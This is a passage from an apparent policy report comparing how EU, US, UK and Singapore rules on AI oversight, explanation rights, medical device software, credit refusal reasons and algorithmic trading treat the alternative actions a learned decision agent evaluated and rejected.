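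The article lists what overseers must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The first items, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, are to understand the system's capacities and limitations, stay aware of automation bias, and interpret the output correctly with the help of any available interpretation tools. SafeguardsAI's *EU AI Act Implementation Guide* paraphrases the rest. The overseer must be able to decide not to use the system, to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to halt it in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

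Article 14 of the AI Act provides for a person to override a system's recommendation, but this does not guarantee that the person knows the alternatives. A doctor who rejects an agent's recommendation of a low dose, for example, is not entitled under Article 14 to see the agent's estimates for the other treatments. The article does cover evidence, because the overseer must be able to understand the system's limits. It could also cover the agent's ranking of treatments if a regulator decided that nobody can interpret a recommendation correctly without it.

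The duty to provide a way to stop the system comes closest to specifying an alternative, because someone has to decide in advance what a safe state is. The cooling controller can hand over to a conventional system, but for a drug pump, neither stopping nor continuing at the last dose is obviously safe.

A controller may also act too often for anyone to review each choice. The "appropriate and proportionate" proviso presumably allows the overseer to supervise the system's general behaviour and intervene when something looks wrong. An account of the alternatives to each action would then be useful mainly for reviewing actions afterwards, which again depends on the logs.

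### A right to an explanation, with gaps

Of the four articles, only Article 86 gives a right to the person affected by a decision. When a deployer bases a decision on a high-risk system's output, that person can ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only if the decision has legal effects or affects the person to a similar degree, and the person considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

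The AI Act's right to an explanation applies only to the uses listed in Annex III, except critical infrastructure. A borrower who is refused credit can therefore use it, but a patient whose doctor followed a sepsis agent's advice generally cannot, because the agent would be high-risk through medical device law rather than Annex III. Annex III does list emergency triage, so a patient could have a right under the Act to an explanation of why software gave her low priority, but not of the dose she later received.

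The wording also does not clearly include rejected alternatives. The "main elements" of a decision to refuse a loan would normally include the reasons for the refusal, but it is uncertain whether they also include a smaller loan that the lender's software evaluated and rejected.

The start date is also unclear. Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, because it is outside Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which the Omnibus postponed. But the provision that makes an Annex III system high-risk was among those postponed, so a borrower who relied on Article 86 before December 2027 would probably face the objection that no such system is legally high-risk yet. The exemption for older systems could delay the right further for people whose lender keeps using an unchanged model.

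Article 86 also gives way where another EU law already provides the right. For fully automated decisions about individuals, that law is the GDPR.

### Automated decisions under the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. A company relying on the contract or consent exception must let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to meaningful information about the logic involved, and about the significance and envisaged consequences of the processing for that person. These consequences do not include those of other decisions the company could have made.

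Article 22 covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, which excludes many learned controllers. A doctor who genuinely weighs a sepsis agent's advice makes the decision herself, so the article should not apply. If the agent decided without her, the article would largely require explicit consent or a substantial public interest, because the decision would be based on health data, which is sensitive data. An agent selling a bank's own shares usually makes no decision about an individual.

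A decision can fall under Article 22 of the GDPR even if a human formally makes it. In its 2023 judgment in *SCHUFA Holding*, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if another company draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to offer a contract. Credit agencies can therefore be required to explain refusals made by the companies that use their scores.

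The Omnibus did not change Article 22 of the GDPR. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the Omnibus was the AI strand of a broader package that the Commission published on 19 November 2025. A separate proposal in that package would reword Article 22 to make clear that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. This would widen the circumstances in which companies may automate decisions, but would not change what they have to explain. The current wording, which the Court has interpreted, stands unless Parliament and the Council adopt the proposal.

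### The refused phone contract

The leading case on what the explanation must contain began when a mobile operator in Austria refused a customer, called CK in the court papers, a phone contract costing 10 euros a month. The operator refused because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her insufficiently creditworthy. The agency told her only that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", and claimed that trade secrecy protected the rest. Yet the score it disclosed to her indicated very good credit.

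An Austrian court found that the agency had broken the GDPR, but the authority enforcing that ruling decided that the agency had already told CK enough. CK challenged this decision in a Vienna court. The court's expert concluded that she needed at least her data, the mathematical formula, the value the agency gave to each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to disclose scores it had calculated by the same rule over a twelve-month period, so that she could check what it told her.

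In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided on 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union confirmed that people in CK's position have a genuine right to an explanation. Even if the calculation is difficult to explain, the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that they can understand which of their personal data it used and how. The main purpose of the explanation is to let them contest the decision, so it must be concise and intelligible. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough.

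For reinforcement learning, this rules out answering a customer with a neural network's weights or a printout of Q-values. The words "actually applied" also require the explanation to be faithful. A plausible explanation generated by a second program would not satisfy the Court if it did not reflect how the agent made its choice. The judges therefore held that the agency would have to explain any difference between the favourable result it had shown CK and the profile behind the refusal.

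A company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the information to the supervisory authority or court, which decides how much the person may see. The Court rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at risk. A lender therefore could not withhold its agent's reward function from a judge by calling it confidential, though the judge might decide not to show it to the customer.

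### Changing the data or changing the action

The Court of Justice of the European Union wrote in its judgment that the Vienna court "could, inter alia, find" it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell CK how far a variation in her personal data would have led to a different result. This is one acceptable way to explain a credit profile, but the judgment does not oblige every company to provide such information, and a company might satisfy the Court in another way. In its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court is similarly cautious, saying that this information "could in particular be appropriate".

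The passage answers the question of what would have changed the choice, because it keeps the decision procedure fixed and varies the facts about the person. As a hypothetical example, CK might learn that the agency would have approved her if she had lived at her address for two more years. Researchers have developed algorithms that search for such changes in the situations a reinforcement learning agent faces. But the answer may be of little practical use. The expert's examples of CK's data included her date of birth and sex, which she could not change to get a phone contract, though learning that they had counted against her might give her grounds for a complaint.

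CK could reasonably want to know why the operator did not offer her a prepaid plan or ask for a deposit, actions it could have taken instead. Showing her how a different age or address would have changed the result does not explain this. Reinforcement learning adds a complication because some agents occasionally choose actions at random to learn what happens. If a lender's agent refused an applicant in one of these trials, her data may have had no bearing on the refusal, and the lender would have to disclose the experiment to explain the decision honestly.

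The requirement to explain the procedure actually applied may give applicants a stronger basis for learning about alternative actions than the passage about varying the data. Suppose a lender's agent estimates the value of refusing a loan, approving it with a deposit and approving it in full, then picks the action with the highest value. Comparing those actions is the procedure it applied. An explanation that described only the applicant's income would omit the step that determined the result, so the applicant would have a good argument for learning what the agent compared and why refusal ranked highest. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* concerned a score rather than a choice between offers, so the Court did not have to consider that argument.

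## What health regulators require of treatment software

The EU's AI Act generally gives patients no right to an explanation when their doctor follows a sepsis agent's advice. American rules on treatment software do not either, but how they apply depends partly on whether the doctor can question the advice. Whether a program offers the doctor several options or only one helps determine whether it counts as a medical device, and therefore whether the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates it.

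### Four criteria for software that is not a device

In 2016 the US Congress excluded some clinical decision support software, which helps with decisions about diagnosis or treatment, from the legal definition of a medical device. The FDA explains how it interprets this exclusion in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The agency issued the current version on 29 January 2026, replacing one from about three weeks earlier. The guidance is not binding, but it shows companies which products the FDA expects to regulate.

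To fall outside the definition, software must meet all four of these criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns or signals from equipment such as heart monitors.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's diagnosis or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
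4. It enables the professional to review the basis for those recommendations independently, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

The first two criteria sort software by the data it uses. A single laboratory measurement of blood glucose is medical information, which the second criterion allows. Readings from a continuous glucose monitor form a pattern, so software that analyses them is a device. The FDA accepts a continuum between the two and gives examples instead of a cut-off.

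Under the third criterion, software may inform a doctor's decision but not direct it. A list of treatment options, ranked or unranked, qualifies, but a specific treatment output or directive does not. The FDA sets no minimum number of options and does not say that the list must include every reasonable one. An agent with three possible actions could list all three and meet this criterion, even if a doctor would also consider a fourth. Software that advises patients or their carers, rather than professionals, is a device no matter how many options it shows.

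For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that companies explain in plain language what the software is for, what information it uses, and how they developed and tested it. The explanation should describe the data and any clinical studies well enough for a doctor to judge whether they apply to her patients. For each patient, the software should also point out anything that might weaken its recommendation, such as a missing test result. The FDA's recommendations apply regardless of how complex the software is or whether the company keeps its algorithm secret.

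Most of this is evidence about the software in general, but the FDA's examples also cover how the software ranked the options. In one example, a program that ranks approved chemotherapy drugs for a cancer patient is not a device, because it shows the doctor the basis for the ranking and identifies the studies that most closely match the patient. A program that ranks depression treatments in much the same way is a device, because it neither supplies the full study reports nor identifies the closest matches.

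The criteria do not require software to predict how the patient would do on the second-ranked drug, or to identify what would have moved that drug to the top. A doctor could sometimes work out what would have moved it when the software follows a guideline, because the FDA suggests showing how the patient's data matched the guideline's conditions, and she could see which condition ruled a treatment out. She could not do this with a neural network, which has no such conditions to show.

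### When one recommendation is enough

The FDA has since relaxed its 2022 guidance, which treated software as a device if it gave the user one selected solution instead of a list of options or complete information. According to Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026), critics, including the chairman of the Senate committee responsible for health, argued that the agency had added conditions with no basis in the statute. They had a reasonable case on the list requirement, because the statute's third criterion refers to "supporting or providing recommendations" and does not mention a list.

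In 2026, the FDA dropped the sentence about lists but still says that a specific treatment output or directive fails the third criterion. But it added that it does not intend to enforce the device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other requirements. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) calls the changes to this criterion perhaps the most significant in the guidance, "but also a bit confusing".

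In the FDA's examples, the exception covers a program that recommends a specific antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics. It would not cover the program if it also analysed laboratory spectra to diagnose the infection. The exception also covers a program that estimates a patient's risk of future heart disease or stroke, unless the prediction is for the next 24 hours.

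The FDA does not explain how it will judge whether only one option is appropriate, according to an article in the National Law Review. This gap is serious for reinforcement learning because a doctor who sees only an agent's highest-valued action cannot tell whether the other actions would be disastrous or almost as good. To rely on the exception, the agent's maker would need to know how the alternatives compared and have medical grounds for ruling them out. A low Q-value for an alternative would not be enough, because the training data may include too few patients who received that treatment.

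According to the same article, software for urgent decisions still seemed to fail the third criterion as well as the fourth in the 6 January version, perhaps by oversight. The FDA removed that wording on 29 January. The change is listed as a minor correction in the revision history of *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript of the document by the consultancy Innolitics. It makes little practical difference because software for urgent decisions still fails the fourth criterion. The FDA reasons that a doctor in a hurry is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation.

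### Why the sepsis agent would be a device

The hypothetical sepsis agent, which recommends either fluids alone or fluids with a low or high dose of vasopressor, would probably fail every criterion. A redesign could fix some of these failures.

| Criterion | Problem for the sepsis agent | Could a redesign fix it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No signals or patterns | It probably analyses repeated blood pressure readings | Perhaps, by using only isolated measurements |
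| 2. Medical information only | Repeated readings count as a pattern | Perhaps, in the same way |
| 3. Recommendations, not directives | It gives one treatment | Yes, by listing all three |
| 4. Independent review | The decision is urgent | No |

Patients in intensive care are usually monitored continuously. Using less frequent readings might not help, because the FDA treats even hourly heart-rate and oxygen measurements from a patient's record as a pattern. The AI Clinician, a research system that recommends doses for four-hour periods, would be harder to classify. An agent limited to isolated measurements would also lose information about whether the patient was getting better or worse, which matters a great deal in choosing a treatment.

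The third criterion is the easiest to meet, because the agent already has a value for each treatment and could show the doctor all three in order. The exception for a single appropriate option would not apply, because the high and low doses have almost the same value (0.70 and 0.71) and doctors disagree about when to use vasopressors.

The fourth criterion is the main obstacle, because the patient's blood pressure is dangerously low and her doctor cannot stop to study how researchers selected the training records. The FDA gives three similar examples. A program that interprets a hospital patient's daily blood chemistry and suggests several intravenous fluids is not a device, provided that it explains the basis for its suggestions. A program that detects sepsis and raises an alarm is a device, as is one that recommends an antidote for poisoning with digoxin, a heart drug. The sepsis agent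 makes recommendations like the first program's, but their urgency makes it a device like the other two.

A better explanation would not change this result, because the FDA would still doubt that the doctor had time to use it, even if it included the agent's training data, its ranking and the expected effects of each dose. A reinforcement learning tool for a less urgent decision would be more likely to stay outside regulation. The tool that chooses treatment for *Helicobacter pylori*, a stomach infection, might qualify if it worked from ordinary medical records, listed several treatments and explained the evidence for each.

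The four criteria therefore encourage companies to show alternatives, but only where the decision is slow enough for the software to be exempt from device regulation. A company that accepts regulation can still sell an agent that shows only the low dose, as long as it satisfies the FDA in other ways.

### What the FDA asks of devices

Makers of many devices must get FDA clearance or approval before selling them, and must supply evidence of how they perform. JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* reports that on 7 January 2026 the FDA withdrew its general guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software. The agency's decision support guidance of 29 January still lists the withdrawn document among its existing policies.

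Insulin dosing is the closest precedent for software that chooses doses repeatedly. US regulations set special controls, meaning extra conditions for a particular type of device, for software that reads a glucose monitor and sends commands to an insulin pump. The maker must supply clinical data on how the software performs in the people who will use it. The software must also record critical events, including the commands it sends, malfunctions, alarms and lost connections. This list is more specific than the logging duty in the EU's AI Act, but it does not include doses the software evaluated and rejected. An investigator could establish that a pump delivered two units of insulin at 3 a.m. without being able to tell whether the controller had also evaluated a one-unit dose.

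If the sepsis agent controlled a drug pump directly, it would be a physiologic closed-loop controller, which measures something in the body and adjusts treatment automatically. The FDA recommends in 2023 guidance that such devices have a fallback mode for when the controller can no longer work safely, for example because a sensor fails. Engineers must therefore choose at least one fallback in advance. This is difficult for a vasopressor because stopping the drug could make the patient's blood pressure collapse.

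A maker that plans to retrain its software can ask the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes, how the maker will test them and what effects they could have. Once the plan is authorised, the maker can make those changes without a new application. A retrained sepsis policy might keep the same average survival rate in tests but switch from low to high doses for a particular group of patients. A useful plan would therefore require the maker to measure overall performance, how often the new policy chose a different treatment from the old one, and for which patients.

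The FDA also published draft guidance in January 2025 on what companies should submit about devices that use AI. It recommends describing the model, its training data and its measured performance, and includes an example of a model card, a short summary of these facts for users. This information would help a doctor decide how far to trust the sepsis agent in general, but it would not show that the agent had valued two treatments almost equally for her patient.

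### Information for hospitals and patients

Separate US rules cover electronic health record software. A rule that the US health department finalized in December 2023 required developers of certified record systems to give users information about the predictive tools they supplied. The rule lists 31 such "source attributes", including a tool's purpose, the data behind it, the uses its developer warns against and the results of tests on outside data. A sepsis agent built into a record system could have come under this rule whether or not it was a medical device. But in December 2025 the department proposed removing the requirement as part of a wider deregulation of health software. Hospitals therefore cannot assume that their supplier has to provide this information.

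In 2024, the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts also published voluntary guiding principles on transparency for medical devices that use machine learning. The principles describe transparency as communicating information about a device's intended use, development and performance, and about its logic "when available", which allows for devices whose logic nobody can explain.

British rules are about to change more substantially. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026), set up to advise the government, published its recommendations on 10 September. Gowling WLG's *AI In Healthcare* (2026) reports that the government accepted all 44 on 6 October. Burges Salmon's *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026) notes that this did not immediately change the law. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA),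 which regulates medical devices in the UK, promised draft guidance on changes to AI devices by December 2026. It is due to consult by spring 2027 on which software counts as a device and how to classify it.

That consultation could lead Britain to draw a line like the FDA's. *Safe, Fast and Trusted*, a response from the technology industry's trade body, techUK, reports that the Commission wants clarity on when certain low-risk decision support tools are not medical devices. An urgent dosing agent is unlikely to count as low-risk, but the MHRA could use the consultation to decide whether showing a doctor several options should matter in Britain too.

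The Commission wants more supervision after a product reaches the market, since an AI system can perform differently in another hospital or after an update. It also supports predetermined change control plans. Mills & Reeve, in *AI In Healthcare* (2026), expects manufacturers to use up-to-date model cards and labels describing a product's purpose, performance and limitations. According to Gowling WLG, the government has also promised to tell patients when their treatment involves AI. That is much less than British doctors already owe their patients, because it does not tell them what other reasonable treatments there were.

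Mills & Reeve also describe the Commission's concern about "liability sinks", in which doctors take the blame for errors partly caused by a system's design. For example, if the sepsis agent shows only one dose and the doctor follows it, she may have to defend a choice among treatments that the software never let her compare. The report leaves specific reforms to work under way elsewhere.

### Whether doctors review the advice

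The fourth US criterion depends on whether software enables a doctor to review its recommendations, not on whether doctors do so. The FDA warns that automation bias gets worse when people have to act quickly, but it says only that developers may need to test usability "in some cases".

The most relevant experiment used the AI Clinician's recommendations. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, asked 86 intensive care doctors to prescribe fluid and vasopressor for patients described on a computer. Each doctor saw 16 cases from a set of 24. For each case, the doctor saw either no advice, the doses that other doctors had prescribed, the AI's recommended doses, or the AI's doses with an explanation. The explanation showed which of the patient's measurements had most influenced the recommendation.

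| Advice shown | Average change in fluid dose (ml per hour) | Average change in vasopressor dose (micrograms per kg per minute) | Time per case (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 83 |
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 | 83 |
| AI recommendation | 90 | 0.05 | 79 |
| AI recommendation with explanation | 85 | 0.05 | 83 |

The changes show how far doses differed, in either direction, from what doctors prescribed without advice. The AI's recommendations had a statistically significant effect on the doses of both drugs, with or without the explanation, but other doctors' doses did not. Adding the explanation made almost no difference to the doses. It also did not significantly affect the time doctors took, so there is little sign that it prompted them to examine the advice more closely.

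These results do not show that the AI made the prescriptions worse, because nobody knew the correct doses. The explanation could also have persuaded some doctors to accept the advice and given others a reason to reject it, which could have left the average change about the same. The cases were written summaries, so the doctors could not watch how a patient responded to treatment.

The study tested only a simple explanation, a list of influential measurements, which does not show why the AI recommended one dose over another or what effect it predicted for each. The AI recommended a single pair of doses with no range or measure of confidence. The screen showing other doctors' doses came closest to presenting alternatives, because it showed how much their choices varied. It had a smaller effect than the AI's advice, but the two are hard to compare because the AI's doses differed from the human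 ones by varying amounts. Showing doctors the AI's second choice and its expected consequences could produce quite different results.

Doctors' opinions of an explanation are a poor substitute for measuring its effect. Senior doctors rated the explanations 1.97 out of 5 for usefulness and less senior doctors rated them 2.22, but these ratings did not predict how closely they followed the advice. Some doctors said the measurements the AI had relied on did not seem physiologically plausible. Such comments are a form of independent review, but they do not establish who was right. The AI may have relied on a quirk of its training data, or it may have found a real pattern that doctors do not usually notice.

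Experiments with deliberately wrong advice test independent review more directly. Nagendran and colleagues cite a study in which only 10 per cent of 50 general practitioners disagreed with wrong AI advice about a skin problem. They also cite a more encouraging study of chest X-rays, in which explanations improved accuracy among people without specialist training in the task, but not among experts.

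In another experiment, reported in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, clinicians choosing antidepressants read short descriptions of patients and saw a correct recommendation, an incorrect one or none. The incorrect recommendation was the treatment that five specialists in psychiatric drugs had scored lowest beforehand. According to Nagendran and colleagues, explanations did not protect the clinicians from the poor recommendations.

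The antidepressant experiment is relevant to the FDA's third criterion because clinicians were misled even though the screen listed five recommended treatments, with one highlighted. Lists may still help, since more clinicians might have followed the bad advice if they had seen only one drug. But the result suggests that highlighting the top choice can undo some of the benefit of a list. A company could meet the third criterion with a ranked list even if most doctors read only the first line.

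More realistic conditions may give doctors a better chance of catching errors. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, doctors treated simulated patients in six physical scenarios and chose doses before seeing the AI's recommendations. After seeing them, they changed their prescription in 105 of 228 trials (46 per cent). Some recommendations were deliberately unsafe, and most doctors rejected those. Doctors whose first choice was far from the average dose were not significantly more likely to accept an unsafe recommendation, so a hospital could not identify the doctors at risk of accepting one by looking for unusual prescribers.

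A doctor who chooses a dose before seeing the AI's can compare the two, even if the software shows no alternatives. But this takes time, which the FDA assumes a doctor treating a patient in septic shock does not have.

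## What financial regulators require of lending and trading models

Regulators treat lending and trading models differently. A refused borrower has a right to reasons, and an American lender has 30 days to answer a completed credit application, which leaves time for a person to study how a model reached its result. A trading agent may place its next order within a fraction of a second, and nobody has a similar right to learn why it sold shares at 10:20 rather than 10:30. Trading rules rely instead on testing, limits, records and a way to stop the program.

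### Reasons for refusing credit

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a US law against discrimination in lending, requires lenders to give reasons when they take "adverse action", such as refusing credit or closing an account. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires these reasons to be specific and to include the principal ones. A lender cannot simply tell applicants that they missed a qualifying score or did not meet its internal standards.

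The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which is responsible for Regulation B, explains in its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, how lenders should choose the reasons they give for denying credit. The reasons must be faithful to the decision, meaning that they accurately describe factors the lender actually considered or scored. If the age of an applicant's car counted against him, the lender has to disclose that, even if the link to repaying a loan is unclear. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted, so it can list "length of residence" without adding that it was too short. The CFPB sets no fixed number of reasons but says that more than four are unlikely to help.

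The stated reasons must also come from the part of the system that refused the applicant. A lender that automatically refuses anyone who has declared bankruptcy must give the bankruptcy as the reason. If an applicant passes the scoring stage and a loan officer then refuses her, the lender must give the officer's reasons. A lender that ran a learned controller behind a set of fixed rules would therefore need logs showing whether the controller or a rule refused the applicant.

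Regulation B does not require lenders to tell applicants much about the other options the lender had. Suppose an agent can refuse a loan, offer a smaller one or approve the full amount. If it offers the smaller loan and the applicant accepts, no adverse action has occurred and the lender does not have to give reasons. If it refuses the loan, the lender must state the facts that counted most against the applicant, but does not have to disclose that the smaller loan scored almost as high as refusal. EU law may require more, because companies there must describe the procedure they actually applied.

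### From a score to a reason

The commentary describes two acceptable ways to find the reasons behind a credit score. The lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for applicants who scored at or just above the pass mark, or with the average for all applicants. The reasons are the factors on which the applicant falls furthest below that average. In this invented example, the pass mark is 80.

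| Factor | Applicant's points | Average, barely accepted | Gap | Average, all applicants | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of residence | 8 | 16 | 8 | 11 | 3 |
| Income | 30 | 33 | 3 | 41 | 11 |
| Repayment history | 30 | 32 | 2 | 35 | 5 |
| Total | 68 | 81 | 13 | 87 | 19 |

Under the first method, the main reason is length of residence, and under the second, it is income. Two lenders with identical scorecards could lawfully give the same person different main reasons.

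Neither reason shows her how to get the loan. Her score would rise to 76 if she matched the barely accepted applicants on length of residence, or to 79 if she matched the average applicant on income. The lender would still refuse her either way.

A counterfactual explanation tells a rejected applicant what change would have led to approval. In *Managing explanations*, a paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) give the example of a mortgage that the lender would have approved if the applicant's average debt had been 15 per cent lower. They suggest that such statements may suit ordinary customers better than technical explanations. Regulation B does not require counterfactual explanations.

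A neural network does not assign points to each factor, so lenders estimate how much each one contributed. One common method, SHAP, divides a prediction among the inputs. Another, LIME, fits a simpler model to slightly altered versions of the applicant's data. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues warn that these methods can misdescribe the model, that small changes in the data can produce very different explanations, and that no accepted test shows whether an explanation is correct. Incorrect explanations are also a legal problem, because a lender that discloses the wrong factor has not given the actual reason for its decision.

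A lender using a reinforcement learning agent would also have to decide whether to explain the value the agent assigned to refusing the loan or the gap between that value and the value of approving it. The gap is better to explain because it led the agent to refuse. A weak economy, for example, might lower both values equally and so dominate an explanation of the first value without having affected the decision.

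### The circulars on complex algorithms

The CFPB once took the position, in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), that lenders could not use an algorithm so complex that they were unable to give specific and accurate reasons for refusing credit. In a second circular, in 2023, it warned lenders against picking the closest reason from a sample form. If an algorithm refused someone because of her profession, for example, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an adequate reason.

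The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page. The consumer-law organisation NCLC (2025) counted 67 documents withdrawn that day and explained how lawyers could still use them in lawsuits.

The withdrawal had limited effect because the Act, Regulation B and the commentary remain. A lender that cannot tell which factors its model used still cannot describe them accurately. But borrowers lost the agency's explicit statement that complexity is no excuse and its warning about sample forms. A court would now have to reach those conclusions from the older texts.

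### The replacement of SR 11-7

Banks also have to manage the risk that their models are wrong, whether the models score borrowers or price bonds. The Federal Reserve issued SR 11-7, the main US guidance on this, in 2011 and replaced it on 17 April 2026 with its *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). Two other bank regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, issued the same revised guidance. The OCC also rescinded its 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models.

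The new guidance divides model checks into three parts. Conceptual soundness concerns the model's design, assumptions and data. Outcomes analysis compares the model's outputs with what happened. Ongoing monitoring looks for deterioration as customers, products or markets change. When a model's theory is hard to assess, the regulators suggest that interpretability measures or comparison with other models may be more practical.

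A bank could compare models and establish that its lending agent loses less money than an ordinary scorecard, but this wouldn't explain why the agent refused a particular applicant instead of approving the loan. Outcomes analysis is also limited, because a bank can observe whether the people it lent to repaid, but not whether the people it refused would have done so. If the agent undervalues loans to a certain group and therefore never makes them, the bank will have no repayment data from those loans to correct the error.

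The guidance is mainly for banks with more than 30 billion dollars in assets, and it is not enforceable. Regulators will not criticise a bank just for departing from it, but they can still act against unsafe practices caused by poor model management. The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, which the regulators consider too new and fast-changing. They do not define agentic AI in the exclusion, but the term usually means software that carries out tasks with little supervision. A reinforcement learning agent that only scores borrowers appears to be covered, but one that sends orders to a market by itself might not be.

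The OCC addressed the excluded systems on 4 November 2026 with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners. It concerns present-day AI, which federal agencies have called "super intelligence" since an executive order in October. The framework covers credit decisions and market activities, and it bases the strength of controls on the harm a system could do rather than on its sophistication. One of its examples is a simple rules-based agent with authority to start transactions, which suggests that the framework also covers agents without a language model.

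The OCC's AI supervisory framework creates no new requirements, but two parts of it are relevant to the actions a system passes over. Examiners can consider whether a bank can trace an output to a rationale good enough for an adverse action notice, according to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026). The same article says the OCC puts real-time credit decisions in its highest risk tier. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* says banks should consider keeping records sufficient to reconstruct significant AI actions. A bank could reconstruct an action without listing the ones the system passed over, though an examiner could reasonably ask for them.

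In October 2026, sources told Reuters that the three US agencies were already asking banks whether they could track and audit the decisions of AI agents and shut the agents down (Khaleej Times, *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say*, 2026).

### Explainability in other countries' guidance

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed guidance on model risk from Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, the UK and the US, and found that only a couple of the texts mention explainability. The rest imply it, for instance by requiring a bank's directors to understand its models. The guidance applies most strictly to risky models, so banks must explain those models most fully, though they are also the hardest to explain.

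The BIS paper, which presents its authors' own views, argues that regulators may in some cases have to accept less explainable models that perform better, provided that banks add safeguards. For models that determine how much capital a bank must hold, these could include limits on where the bank may use them, or a minimum capital requirement that applies whatever the model calculates. This is close to the argument for judging medical AI by trials rather than explanations, but these safeguards limit the damage from a mistaken model even if no one finds the mistake.

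Under the UK Prudential Regulation Authority's 2023 principles, a lack of explainability is one factor that makes a model complex and therefore subject to closer control. A 2024 survey by British regulators found that half of the responding firms only partly understood the AI they used, because other companies had supplied it. In September 2025 the Financial Conduct Authority said it did not plan extra rules for AI and would rely on existing ones.

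Singapore has gone further towards specific guidance. The principles of its central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, already call for firms to let customers ask about AI-driven decisions, appeal them and have them reviewed. In November 2025 the authority proposed AI risk guidelines that list explainability among the controls firms should apply in proportion to the risk. A proportionate duty could justify showing a borrower more than a list of factors, but it does not specify that the lender should disclose the loans it decided not to offer.

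### Rules for trading algorithms

The EU's main rules on automated trading are Article 17 of its second Markets in Financial Instruments Directive (MiFID II) and a technical standard called RTS 6. They apply to algorithms of all kinds and do not mention reinforcement learning.

Before using or substantially updating a trading algorithm, a firm must test that the algorithm behaves as intended, does not contribute to disorderly markets, and keeps working under stress. Its first live use must stay within preset limits, for example on the number of shares and the value of orders. After that, automatic controls must block orders that are too large or too far from the market price. Staff monitor trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds of a problem, and must be able to cancel all of the firm's outstanding orders at once.

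Under RTS 6, compliance staff must have at least a general understanding of how the firm's algorithms work. This is the regulation's closest equivalent to an explanation requirement, and it does not cover individual orders. A regulator can also demand a description of the firm's strategies, its trading parameters and limits, and details of its tests.

Firms must record each material change to their trading software, including who made it and who approved it. Engineers can meet this requirement when they train a policy and freeze it before release. A policy that kept learning while trading would change after every batch of experience, and nobody would approve each change. The firm would have to freeze the policy between approved versions or persuade its regulator that testing the learning process was enough.

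The US market access rule, which the SEC adopted in 2010, requires brokers with direct access to a market to have controls that reject duplicate orders, orders above set credit or capital limits, and orders with an erroneous price or size. Brokers must review the controls every year, and their chief executives must certify them.

The Knight Capital failure shows why such rules put limits ahead of explanations. In August 2012, a fault in the American broker's order router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, and Knight lost over $460 million. The SEC fined it $12 million the next year for inadequate controls. An explanation of the router's options would have come too late, but a working limit on its total orders could have stopped it even if no one knew what had gone wrong.

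### An order sold in slices

Selling many shares at once pushes the price down, so brokers split large sales into slices. A hypothetical trading agent has an hour to sell 120,000 shares. Every ten minutes it chooses how many to sell, in multiples of 10,000. Each 10,000 shares in a slice lower the price of the whole slice by one cent, so a slice of 30,000 costs 30,000 × €0.03 = €900. Because the price might fall while the client waits, the agent also adds a penalty of one cent for each share still unsold at the end of each interval.

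The cheapest schedule is 30,000, 30,000, 20,000, 20,000, 10,000 and 10,000. It costs €2,800 in lower prices and €2,200 in waiting charges, or €5,000 in total. At ten o'clock the agent compares these first slices:

| First slice | Estimated total cost if the agent chooses every later slice |
|---|---|
| 10,000 shares | €5,600 |
| 20,000 shares | €5,200 |
| 30,000 shares | €5,000 |
| 40,000 shares | €5,100 |

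Suppose the client complains that six equal slices of 20,000 would have been better, and a supervisor investigates. EU firms must keep records of their orders for five years, and their transaction reports identify the algorithm responsible for execution. From these records the supervisor can establish what the agent sold, when, and at what price, but anything further depends on what else the firm kept.

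| What the supervisor wants to know | What she would need besides the order records |
|---|---|
| Which slices could the agent have chosen? | The agent's settings on that day |
| How did it rank them? | A log of its estimates, or the exact version of the model and the market data it received |
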